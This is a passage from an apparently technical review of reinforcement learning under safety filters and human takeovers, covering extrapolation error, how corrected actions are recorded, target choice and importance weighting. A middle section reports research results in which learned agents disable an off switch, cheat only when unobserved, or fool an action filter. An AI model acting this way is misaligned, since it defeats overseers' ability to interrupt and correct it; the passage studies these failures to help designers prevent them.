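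If the environment is deterministic, a policy that takes only recorded actions can be evaluated exactly from one record of each step. This result motivates methods that keep the learner near the data.

### Two identical networks, one of which only watches

These failures have several possible causes. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) emphasizes bootstrapping from actions outside the data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried to separate the causes in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modeled their study on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same things but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

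In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of Double-DQN networks, a variant of DQN that overestimates less, on 57 Atari games. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and received the same batches in the same order. The networks started from different random weights, and only one of them played. Training covered 200 million steps of play, with a separate test of each network after every million.

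The watching network generally failed to learn from the same data that its twin, the playing network, learned from successfully. The two tended to agree about the actions that the playing network usually took and to disagree about the rest. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. In about 12 of the 57 games, the watching network badly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

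Different starting weights can't explain all of this. In a forked variant, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally and then split it into two identical copies. The first copy stopped learning and kept playing, and the second trained on that play. The second copy began with a strong policy and trained on data from that same policy, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. Training the second copy on the final replay buffer instead, which held data from many versions of the policy, only slowed the collapse.

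To test bootstrapping, they trained the watching network on the playing network's targets, so both networks had the same targets. This removed the overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap. They then dropped bootstrapping in the forked setup and trained the copy to predict the actual returns from the games. The copy predicted these returns well for the recorded actions, but its play still collapsed. In these games, bootstrapping makes the failure worse but is not necessary for it. This weakens the account in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, although the runaway weight above shows why the amplification can still matter a great deal.

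The remaining tests varied the data and the network, on four of the Atari games or on small control tasks:

| Change | Effect on the watching network |
|---|---|
| Player takes more random actions | Closer to the player's performance |
| Game randomly repeats the player's previous action | No substantial change |
| Larger replay buffer for the watching network | Slower decline, but mostly still a decline |
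| More updates on the same data | Worse |
| Wider networks | Smaller gap |
| Deeper networks | Larger gap |
| Watching network copies the player's value estimates for every action | Much smaller gap, none in some games |
| Watching network trains only its last layer and shares the rest with the player | Performs as well as the player |

Randomness helped when it added new choices to the data, but not when it came from the game. In the copying test, the watching network was also given a target for the actions that nobody took, and the same network could then mostly learn to play. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the failure is training a flexible network on data that contain too little information about some actions.

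### How much of its own data does a learner need?

In the test most relevant to partial demonstrations, both networks played and filled separate buffers, and the second network trained on a random mixture of data from both buffers. The gap between the networks shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the second network's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

A small share of the learner's own data can have this much effect because the learner tends to choose actions whose values it overestimates. Its data therefore test the errors that matter most to its current policy. Another agent's data would test those errors only by chance.

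Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a very different learner in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They used DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model, on 31 tasks that included continuous control of simulated robots. Agents trained only on another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that collected it. They did worse still when trained on just the second half of the buffer, collected when the first agent was already skilled. In a maze, only the agent that collected the data reached the goal, and the places along its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the buffer. The two kinds of agent that trained on its data wandered into areas the data barely covered, and the places along their routes appeared a median of 54.5 and 37 times.

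Adding 10% of self-generated data at regular intervals brought performance back to the acting agent's level. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its model predicted the agent's own test runs much less accurately than the stored ones. This worked about as well with an average of 5.67% self-generated data, ranging from 0.5% in Space Invaders to 9.8% in a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object. In Space Invaders, the watching agent could already manage without any. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake also helped, so the data don't have to be self-generated, but on two hard tasks purely exploratory data led to much worse performance than task-directed data.

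Even a learner that collects all its own data has a mild form of the problem. Voelcker and colleagues trained a simulated dog to walk with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and included the usual protections against overestimation. They held back 5% of transitions as a test set, then reset the simulator to those states and tried the current policy's actions there. The critic's error was larger on these actions than on the held-back ones. Overestimation also increased with the number of updates per step of experience, a setting that engineers often raise when real experience is hard to collect. Replacing 5% of each batch with a learned model's predictions for the current policy's actions stabilised training.

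### What changes under a guard

Most guarded learners seem safe if we consider only the share of data they generated themselves. In Li and colleagues' driving experiments, for example, the learner generated nearly three quarters of its data. Chen and colleagues found similar shares sufficient in continuous control, which somewhat weakens the objection that Atari games are unlike driving or robotics.

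The learner's share of the data doesn't show whether that data includes its mistakes. At the road's edge, the learner generates 20 of every 100 steps, the top of the 10 to 20% range, but none of them includes the action it gets wrong. In the mixing tests by Ostrovski and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the learner acted freely, so its data included its mistakes. Neither group tested removing only the mistakes, so their percentages can't be treated as safe minimums for a guarded learner. A tolerant switch should do less damage than a strict one, because it lets small errors through and the critic may generalise from them to larger ones, but these experiments don't test that either.

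The problem can also stay hidden for a long time. While the guard is on, the expert corrects a bad policy's mistakes, and the critic's predictions match the rewards in the buffer. The critic's wrong estimate for keeping straight does no harm until somebody removes the guard.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. They trained a critic to estimate how safe a robot's actions are, so that a filter could adjust unsafe ones. The usual training data come from a policy that only tries to stay safe, and such a policy might never grasp the object. The critic then has to evaluate grasping and lifting with little data on either. They therefore drew half of the training trajectories from a policy that performs the task. They tested both versions on a real robot arm that held an open bag of sweets and followed an unsafe lifting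 motion. Without the mixture, the filter let through erratic movements and the robot spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The comparison used only ten runs per method, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from extrapolation error. The critic trained inside a learned model, where spills do no harm. A learner on a real road can't fill the gap so safely, and a model trained only on guarded driving would also have to extrapolate to predict what happens after a refused action.

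Takeover data can also spread inflated values even when the learner does not have to guess the value of an action missing from the data. *Q-OIL* adds a reward bonus to steps that a human controls, to draw the robot towards the corrections. With a single critic, bootstrapping would carry the bonus back to the steps before the takeover and reward the robot for the behaviour that made the human step in. The method therefore trains a second critic without the bonus and uses it for all bootstrapped values.

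Expert data are not harmful in themselves, and they can fill gaps in the learner's own data. *ROVE* (2026) compares two critics for a humanoid robot that wipes handwriting off a board. The critic trained without human recordings overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing. The critic trained with them gave those states lower values and tracked the task's actual progress more closely. The robot rarely recovered from these states by itself, and the human recordings showed how to recover. The comparison covers a single held-out run, but it is consistent with the example of the road with three edges, where the learner needs the expert's help to collect a useful amount of data at the last edge.

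## Whose action should be recorded, and should the learner expect future takeovers?

A guard can leave the critic without data on a dangerous action. The way takeovers are recorded can add a different error by crediting an outcome to an action that didn't cause it. For example, the learner may propose to keep straight at the road's edge, but the guard steers back and the car earns a reward of 1. The designer has to decide which action gets that reward, and whether the value of a state should include the guard's help later in the drive. The designer has to make both decisions before correcting the data, and both depend mostly on whether the guard will still be there after training.

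### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record a step in which a safety controller has changed the learner's action. The system can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from its reward, or the executed action. It can also store both actions as separate records, with the penalty applied only to the record of the proposed action.

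Suppose the controller at the road's edge never makes a mistake, so the car steers back and earns 1 on all 100 visits. The learner still proposes to keep straight on 80 of them, and each correction costs a penalty of 2. The critic then trains on these records:

| What the system stores | Records of steering back | Records of keeping straight |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 20, average reward 1 | 80, average reward 1 |
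| Proposed action with penalty | 20, average reward 1 | 80, average reward −1 |
| Executed action | 100, average reward 1 | None |
| Both | 100, average reward 1 | 80, average reward −1 |

Storing the proposed action makes the guard part of the environment. The critic learns that keeping straight is worth 1, which is correct while the guard is present but 11 too high once it is removed. If the expert sometimes keeps straight too, as in the original example, proposals to keep straight are worth 0.45 on average. This gives the learner a slight reason to avoid them, but only because of the expert's mistakes.

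Storing the executed action keeps every record accurate for the unguarded road, but it leaves no data on keeping straight, which can lead to extrapolation error. The penalty fills that gap with a number the designer chose. A value of −1 is enough to make the learner prefer steering back, although no real drive would produce that value.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The distance between the proposed and executed actions depends on how the guard corrects the proposal. Suppose a fast car skids if it steers beyond 0.6 of full lock in either direction, and the learner proposes 0.9 to the right.

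Projection executes the nearest safe action, 0.6 to the right. Replacement either draws an action at random from the safe range, between 0.6 left and 0.6 right, or hands control to a failsafe controller, which might straighten the wheel.

Masking prevents the learner from choosing an unsafe action. When there are only a few possible actions, it sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the whole action range down to the safe range, so the proposal of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and a harmless proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.3.

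Each method leaves a different pattern in the data. If the learner's proposals are spread evenly from full left to full right, 40% of them are unsafe. Projection moves these to the boundary, so 20% of all executed actions are exactly 0.6 left and another 20% are exactly 0.6 right. A failsafe controller that always straightens the wheel replaces all the unsafe proposals with one action. Random replacement spreads them over the safe range, which adds exploration but makes it harder for the learner to use what it knows. Masking by shrinking keeps the shape of the learner's distribution.

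Krasowski and colleagues tested the guards on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to hold its position despite random disturbances. They trained three off-policy algorithms (SAC, TD3 and DQN) and two versions of PPO, an on-policy method, with ten random seeds each. When the algorithms trained on proposed actions without a penalty, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often. Projection also tended to leave the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step.

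They then compared the recording options under replacement and projection. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with either guard. It also beat the average of the same algorithms trained without a guard. Storing the executed action, alone or as part of "both", improved results under projection but worsened them under replacement.

The difference probably comes from how far each guard moves the action. In the steering example, projection moves the proposal by 0.3, while random replacement moves it by 0.9 on average. After projection, the executed action is more likely to be one the learner might have chosen. The harm from storing executed actions was most visible with PPO, which assumes its data come from the current policy. Since PPO accounts for two of the five algorithms in the average, the result may overstate the risk for an off-policy learner. Krasowski and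 colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing executed actions only for off-policy methods.

A constant penalty was enough for the quadrotor. The paper warns that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that the learner may find a way to collect reward that defeats the penalty's purpose. This small stabilisation task also provides little evidence about experts that take over for many steps, because its safety controller corrected one action at a time.

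### Whose next action belongs in the target?

The stored action determines which value the critic updates. The target also needs an action for the next state, and that choice is ambiguous when a guard can override the learner. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this problem using a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds a rule to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that gives the probability of each executed action for a given policy and state, written $\mu(a|s)$ in the earlier notation.

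Their algorithms store the executed action $a$. The next action can then come from the learner's policy,

$$Q^{\text{virtual}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\,Q^{\text{virtual}}(s',a')$$

or from the mixed behaviour policy,

$$Q^{\text{empirical}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu(\cdot|s')}\,Q^{\text{empirical}}(s',a')$$

The virtual version is so named because the guard may never let $a'$ happen. The empirical version uses actions that the environment actually receives.

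The virtual and empirical targets can differ greatly for the same record. In the original example, the learner alone averages −7.8 at the road's edge and the guarded car averages 0.56. One step earlier, with no reward on the way and $\gamma = 0.9$, the virtual target is $0.9 \times (-7.8) = -7.02$ and the empirical target is $0.9 \times 0.56 = 0.504$. If the learner could take a detour worth 0, the detour would be better under the virtual estimate, but driving on would be better under the empirical estimate.

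Storing proposed actions leads to a third set of values:

| Stored action | Next action in the target | Value of keeping straight at the edge | Value one step earlier | What the values assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | Learner's | −10 | −7.02 | No guard |
| Executed | Mixed policy's | −10 | 0.504 | This action goes through, and the guard acts later |
| Proposed | Learner's | 0.45 | 0.504 | The guard acts now and later |

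The middle row is odd because a learner that uses it expects help at every step except the current one. Langlois and Everitt show that this can leave the learner without any stable policy. In their example, the guard changes an action only if the policy chooses it every time, and no policy is best according to its own value estimates.

### The off switch and the whisky

Q-learning's target uses the highest-valued next action, whoever is in control, so the correct solution is the same as in an environment without a guard. Langlois and Everitt prove this in one line and consider it one of their more significant results, because it means that a designer can train a learner to ignore takeovers by choosing the right target.

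They compare Q-learning with Sarsa, a related on-policy method whose target uses a single next action instead of the maximum. In ordinary training, that action is both the one the learner chooses and the one the environment receives. Under a guard, the two differ, so Sarsa has a virtual and an empirical version, depending on which action the target uses. The fourth method is an evolution strategy, which has no critic and selects for policies with a higher total reward.

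The tests included two small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions are then random, which makes the goal harder to reach. To make learning easier, Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid and biased the random actions away from the goal.

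| Algorithm | On-policy? | Next action in the target | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Highest-valued | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | Learner's | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | None | Yes | No |

Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy methods ignore such changes and on-policy methods adapt to them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample: it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. What matters is the quantity that the algorithm estimates or maximises. (Virtual Sarsa was less stable in the off-switch task, where individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies.)

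An off-policy actor-critic method can also use either a virtual or an empirical target. If its buffer contains executed actions, the standard SAC target is virtual, because it samples the next action from the current policy. For an empirical target, the program would apply the switch to that sample and substitute the expert's action if the switch rejects it. This is possible for EGPO, which has a formula for the switch and a trained expert. A human supervisor can't say what they would have done in every state of every training batch. The buffer does contain the next executed action, but that action reflects the learner and supervisor as they were when it was recorded.

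No algorithm in the table behaves well in both grid worlds. Ignoring takeovers is useful when a supervisor operates the off switch, but harmful when the agent has damaged its own ability to act. Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can fix the whisky problem by storing the action the agent intended instead of the one it took while drunk. Drunkenness then becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle. This works only if the change to an action depends on the policy's choices in the current state, not on its behaviour in other states.

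In their third test, the supervisor's decision to interrupt does depend on what the policy would do elsewhere. The agent can perform a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both it can get 1 extra reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The real task gives 2 more reward than the simulated one. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy, and if the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor ends the real attempt with a reward of −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa choose the real task, try to cheat and get caught. Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid this penalty by choosing the simulation and cheating there. The evolution strategy learns to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality, which gives the highest reward. Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa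 are preferable here despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

### Interruptions that the learner should ignore

This work builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong about supervisors who temporarily replace an agent's policy with a fixed one. The aim is a learner that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. As Langlois and Everitt report, Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, ignore the interruptions in the long run, while ordinary Sarsa adapts to them. Langlois and Everitt's framework extends the Q-learning result to guards that respond to the policy itself.

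Their convergence theorem, like that of ordinary Q-learning, requires the environment to receive every action repeatedly in every state, so a proposal the guard refuses doesn't count. Occasionally choosing a random action, the usual remedy, doesn't help because the guard also intercepts random actions that look dangerous.

A perfect guard violates this condition. The virtual target is still the right one for a learner that will later drive alone, but it requires the value of keeping straight at the road's edge, which can't be estimated from the buffer. The condition would hold if the expert occasionally made mistakes or the switch sometimes let bad proposals through, but this would cause some crashes.

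If the guard will stay and the program can compute the safe actions, it can leave the missing value out of the target. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of DQN with masking in which the maximum in the target covers only safe next actions. One step before the edge, the target is then $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, whatever value the critic assigns to keeping straight.

### If the guard stays after training

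If the guard will stay in place after training, it makes sense to store the actions the learner proposes and let it treat the guard as part of the environment. The value of a proposed action then matches what will happen when the learner proposes it after training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce long-run performance. The proof assumes a perfect safety filter, which always produces a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. An action is safe if it keeps the system within the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever.

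The filter doesn't change the actions of a policy that proposes only safe ones, so the learner can still use every safe policy and get its usual return. Any policy combined with the filter is also a safe policy. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. Standard convergence results still apply, because the environment and filter together form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

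The filter has to follow the same rule throughout training and deployment, and episodes have to start in a safe state. Human supervisors don't meet the first requirement, because they step in at different moments even when they watch the same video twice. The expert that refuses to let the learner overtake a slow car isn't perfect in this sense, because it blocks safe actions. A learner under such an expert can still find the best policy the expert allows, but that policy may be worse than the best safe policy. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly training converges.

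Oh and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on two simulated car tasks, one with a goal among pillars and one with a circular track inside walls. With a filter that simulated each proposed action before allowing it, SAC had no safety violations in any of the five runs per task, and its final returns were at least as high as without the filter. On the circular track, it also improved faster. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods had.

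Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the same theorem to a filter learned from data, so the guarantee is only approximate. They trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk near areas it must not enter. In simulation, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. A policy can't plan around the filter's corrections if it has never experienced them. When they left filtered outcomes out of training on a circular car task, the policy's return with the filter fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%.

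A learner that can plan around a guard may also learn to exploit the guard's weaknesses. Langlois and Everitt cite the experiments in *Trial without Error*, where an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem in theory, since a perfect filter has no weaknesses to exploit.

### When different proposals have the same outcome

Storing proposed actions can also leave the actor without a useful signal. If the car may steer no further than 0.6, a projecting guard changes proposals of 0.7 and 1.0 to 0.6, so both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

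An actor-critic method improves a continuous action by following the slope of the critic's estimate. Beyond 0.6 the true values are flat, so they give a learner that proposes 1.0 no slope to follow back towards the safe range. This may do little harm while the guard is there, but once it is removed, an action of 0.7 could cause a short skid and an action of 1.0 a crash.

Some systems instead build the projection into the policy as its last layer and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. That change is exactly zero when the proposal is beyond the boundary. If the action also includes braking, the learner still gets a signal about the brake, because projection removes only the part of the signal that points across the boundary. When the guard is part of the environment, the critic has to learn the flat region from data and usually approximates it imperfectly.

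Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that design could match or outperform the other.

When the guard is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. With a squared penalty, the proposal of 0.7 is penalized by $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the proposal of 1.0 by $0.4^2 = 0.16$. This gives the critic a slope back toward 0.6. A constant penalty can separate safe from unsafe proposals, but it leaves the critic flat beyond the boundary.

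Replacement by a fixed controller hides even more, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposal at all. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, therefore blend the learner's action with the action of a safe controller:

$$\hat a = (1-\lambda(s))\,a + \lambda(s)\,a^{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes more dangerous. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a proposal of 0.9 and a safe action of 0 produce an executed action of 0.45. The executed action still changes by half as much as the learner's proposal, so the actor gets a learning signal. The variance of the learner's random exploration scales with $(1-\lambda)^2$, so it falls to a quarter.

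Blending the learner's action with the safe controller's can be unsafe. If the learner would pass an obstacle on the right and the safe controller would pass it on the left, the average may lead into it. Cao and colleagues reserve abrupt takeovers for when a specific action fails a check. Their method also needs a safe controller that can supply an action in every state, while a human supervisor supplies one only during takeovers.

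### If the guard comes off

Many guards are temporary, as when a supervisor watches a robot during training and then leaves it to work alone. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes made before an agent settles on a policy from changes made afterwards. An agent can adapt to the earlier changes, but a policy that has been trained and frozen cannot adapt to the removal of its guard.

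In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much harm this can do. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure eight, stored the proposed actions and penalised the squared size of each correction. A perfect flight would earn a total reward of 250.

| Weight of the penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
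| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the learner relied on the filter and flew very badly without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed the difference in average return between flying with and without the filter, and lowered the return with the filter by only 3.4 points. Returns without the filter still varied much more between flights, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14, and every version broke the safety limits at least sometimes. A strong penalty can therefore reduce a learner's dependence on the filter without making the learner safe on its own.

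Adding a filter only after training also lowers performance. Policies trained with no filter and no penalty averaged 222.1 alone, but only 200.2 with a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter during and after training. If this isn't possible, it is safer to store executed actions and use the learner's own next action in the target, since the resulting values assume that no filter will intervene.

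Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tried to train a policy for this situation. Their simulated robots share an arena with obstacles and must reach their goals without colliding. A central filter prevents collisions during training, but it needs information from every robot, and its workload grows with the number of robots. With 20 robots, each correction takes 16.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for one robot's own policy.

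Gadipudi and colleagues trained teams of three robots among four obstacles, then removed the filter. Robots trained with SAC reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes. The researchers attribute the collisions to action aliasing, which had led the critic to overrate unsafe proposals. Robots trained with implicit Q-learning, which used only executed actions and never evaluates actions outside the data, collided in 8.0% of episodes. The comparison changes both the algorithm and the stored action, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

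Storing executed actions also doesn't help in states that are missing from the buffer. The filter had kept the robots apart, so neither method had learned what to do when another robot was already too close. When the researchers put 16 robots in the arena without retraining, both methods had collisions in every episode.

Their solution is to distil the filter into the policy, which means training the policy to reproduce the filter's answers. The program invents states in which robots are about to collide, asks the filter for a safe action in each and trains the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter those states. With this addition, neither method had any collisions in the test with three robots:

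| Training method | Collisions with 3 robots | Collisions with 16 robots | Goals reached with 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

Most of the safety evidently comes from distillation. Adding reinforcement learning helps robots in the larger team reach their goals, but it also leads to more collisions than distillation alone.

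Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the damage that an imperfect copy of the filter can do. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle beyond a required safety margin. The filter lets $h$ shrink no faster than $\alpha h$ per second, so a robot has to slow down as it gets close. Suppose the policy breaks this speed limit by at most $\nu$. For robots that control their velocity directly, a time step of $\Delta t$ then gives

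$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu$$

Each step adds a new error of at most $\Delta t\,\nu$ and shrinks the old ones by the factor $1-\alpha\,\Delta t$, so the total never exceeds $\nu/\alpha$, however long the robot drives. With $\alpha = 2$ and an excess speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot enters its safety margin by no more than 5 centimetres. The size of $\nu$ depends on how closely the policy copies the filter in the states the robot reaches, so the invented states have to cover those.

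The researchers also flew the policies on small real quadrotors, up to five at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

Distillation could close the gap at the road's edge in the same way. If the guard is a program, the learner can query it on thousands of invented states just before a crash. A human supervisor could answer only a few such queries. As with DAgger's labels, the answers would give the critic no reward or next state.

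## Can importance weights correct the mismatch?

Importance weighting works with the records that already exist. It changes how much each one counts, so that an average over guarded data matches what the learner would get alone. The weight is the importance ratio, the probability of the recorded action under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the mixed behaviour policy:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

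For any quantity $f$, such as the reward, the $\mu$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\rho(s,a)\,f(s,a)\right] = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[f(s,a)\right]$$

At the road's edge, the learner keeps straight with probability 0.8 and the guarded car does so with probability 0.04, so the importance weight for keeping straight is 20. The weight for steering back is 0.2/0.96, or about 0.21. In 100 visits, the 4 crashes count as 80 and the 96 recoveries as 20, the same proportions the learner would produce alone. The weighted average reward is $0.04 \times 20 \times (-10) + 0.96 \times 0.21 \times 1 = -7.8$, which is what the learner would earn without the guard.

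For a run of several steps, the weight is the probability of the whole run under the learner divided by its probability under the mixed policy. Both contain the environment's transition probabilities $P$, which cancel, so nobody has to know them:

$$\frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\prod_t \mu(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)} = \prod_t \rho(s_t,a_t)$$

### Which updates need a ratio?

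A one-step critic update doesn't need the action ratio $\rho$, because the update doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action, and the learner's policy chooses the next one. Multiplying the error by $\rho$ would only make the network fit some actions more closely than others.

Some critics sum several recorded rewards before bootstrapping, which propagates distant rewards back faster. Those rewards depend on the actions in between, so the guard affects them. One step before the road's edge, the two-step return in the guarded data averages 0.504, like the empirical target, while the learner's own value is −7.02. Weighting the return by the importance ratio for the action at the edge brings the average back to −7.02. Without the ratios, multi-step returns train the critic to estimate values as if the guard will keep taking over.

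A policy gradient, which raises the probability of recorded actions in proportion to their value, also needs the ratio. Islam and colleagues give the usual off-policy form:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu,\;a\sim\mu}\left[\rho(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

SAC's actor avoids the ratio because it draws new actions for the critic to score. When an algorithm uses this formula at the road's edge, it weights the expert's good corrections by 0.21 and the expert's rare mistakes by 20. These weights are correct for improving on the learner's current behaviour, but they make little use of the expert's knowledge.

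State shift remains in all of these updates because the states still come from $d_\mu$. Islam and colleagues point out that most off-policy actor-critic methods leave it uncorrected. On the road with three edges, the third edge accounts for 32% of edge visits in the guarded data, but would account for only 3% if the learner acted alone. This difference wouldn't affect a lookup table, but a network that can't fit every state well may fit the third edge at the expense of the first.

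### How many records does the correction need?

The weighted average is right in the long run, but a single estimate can be far off. Each crash contributes $20 \times (-10) = -200$ to the sum, and each recovery contributes 0.21. A hundred visits contain four crashes on average, but two or six are also common. Two crashes give an estimate of −3.8, while six give −11.8, which is below the worst possible reward.

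The variance of one weighted reward is about 1,540, so estimating the learner's average return with a standard error of 1 takes about 1,540 guarded visits. Without the guard, it would take about 19. In this example, reaching that precision also involves more crashes with the guard than without it. The 1,540 guarded visits contain about 62 crashes, all caused by the expert, while the 19 unguarded visits contain about 15.

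A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. The estimate is then −6.3 with two crashes and −8.5 with six, so it stays within the range of possible rewards. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grow.

Noise grows quickly with the number of steps. The mean squared ratio at the edge is $0.04 \times 20^2 + 0.96 \times 0.21^2 \approx 16$, so roughly 16 weighted records are as informative as one of the learner's own. If keeping straight did not end the drive, the mean square of the product over five such decisions in a row would be about $16^5$, or a million. In 82% of these five-step records the car always steers back, and the weight is 0.0004. In one record in ten million the car would keep straight all five times, giving a weight of 3.2 million, and the average is correct only if that record eventually appears in the data.

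If the expert never keeps straight, no amount of data can correct the estimate. Every record shows steering back, with a weight of 0.2 and a reward of 1, so the weighted average is 0.2. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 1, but the true value is still −7.8. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be 1 when the data cover everything the learner might do. It is 0.2 here because the learner puts 80% of its probability on an action with no records.

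### What clipping changes

Retrace, an algorithm that Munos and colleagues published in 2016, limits each ratio to 1 so that their product can't grow. It starts from the critic's current estimate and adds the errors of later steps:

$$y = Q(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{t} c_i\Big)\,\delta_t, \qquad c_i = \lambda\min(1,\rho_i)$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)$$

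The first error, $\delta_0$, gives the ordinary one-step target. The rest carry later surprises back, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far.

Suppose the critic wrongly values keeping straight at 3 and correctly values steering back at 1. One step before the edge, the one-step target is $0.9 \times (0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1) = 2.34$. A record in which the car keeps straight has an error of $-10 - 3 = -13$. Weighting these records by the full ratio of 20 lowers the average target to −7.02, the correct value. Retrace with $\lambda = 1$ clips the ratio to 1 and lowers the average target only to 1.87.

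Clipping affects how fast Retrace learns, but Retrace still reaches the correct value eventually, at least for a lookup table in which every action keeps appearing. The same crash records also train the estimate for keeping straight. Once that estimate is −10, the errors at the edge are zero whatever their weight, and the one-step part gives −7.02 by itself.

The drawback is that Retrace uses little information from steps that follow disagreements between the learner and expert. Each steering-back record multiplies the influence of later steps by 0.21, so after five of them that influence is almost zero. Retrace then behaves much like a one-step update and depends just as heavily on the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data.

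V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in 2018 for a training system called IMPALA, estimates state values instead:

$$v = V(s_0) + \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\min(\bar c,\rho_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho,\rho_t)\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

The cap $\bar c$ affects only the speed of learning, as in Retrace. The cap $\bar\rho$ changes the answer. A state value averages over actions, so the ratio has to correct how often each one occurs, and a clipped ratio does this incompletely. V-trace converges to the value of a policy between the learner's and the mixed one:

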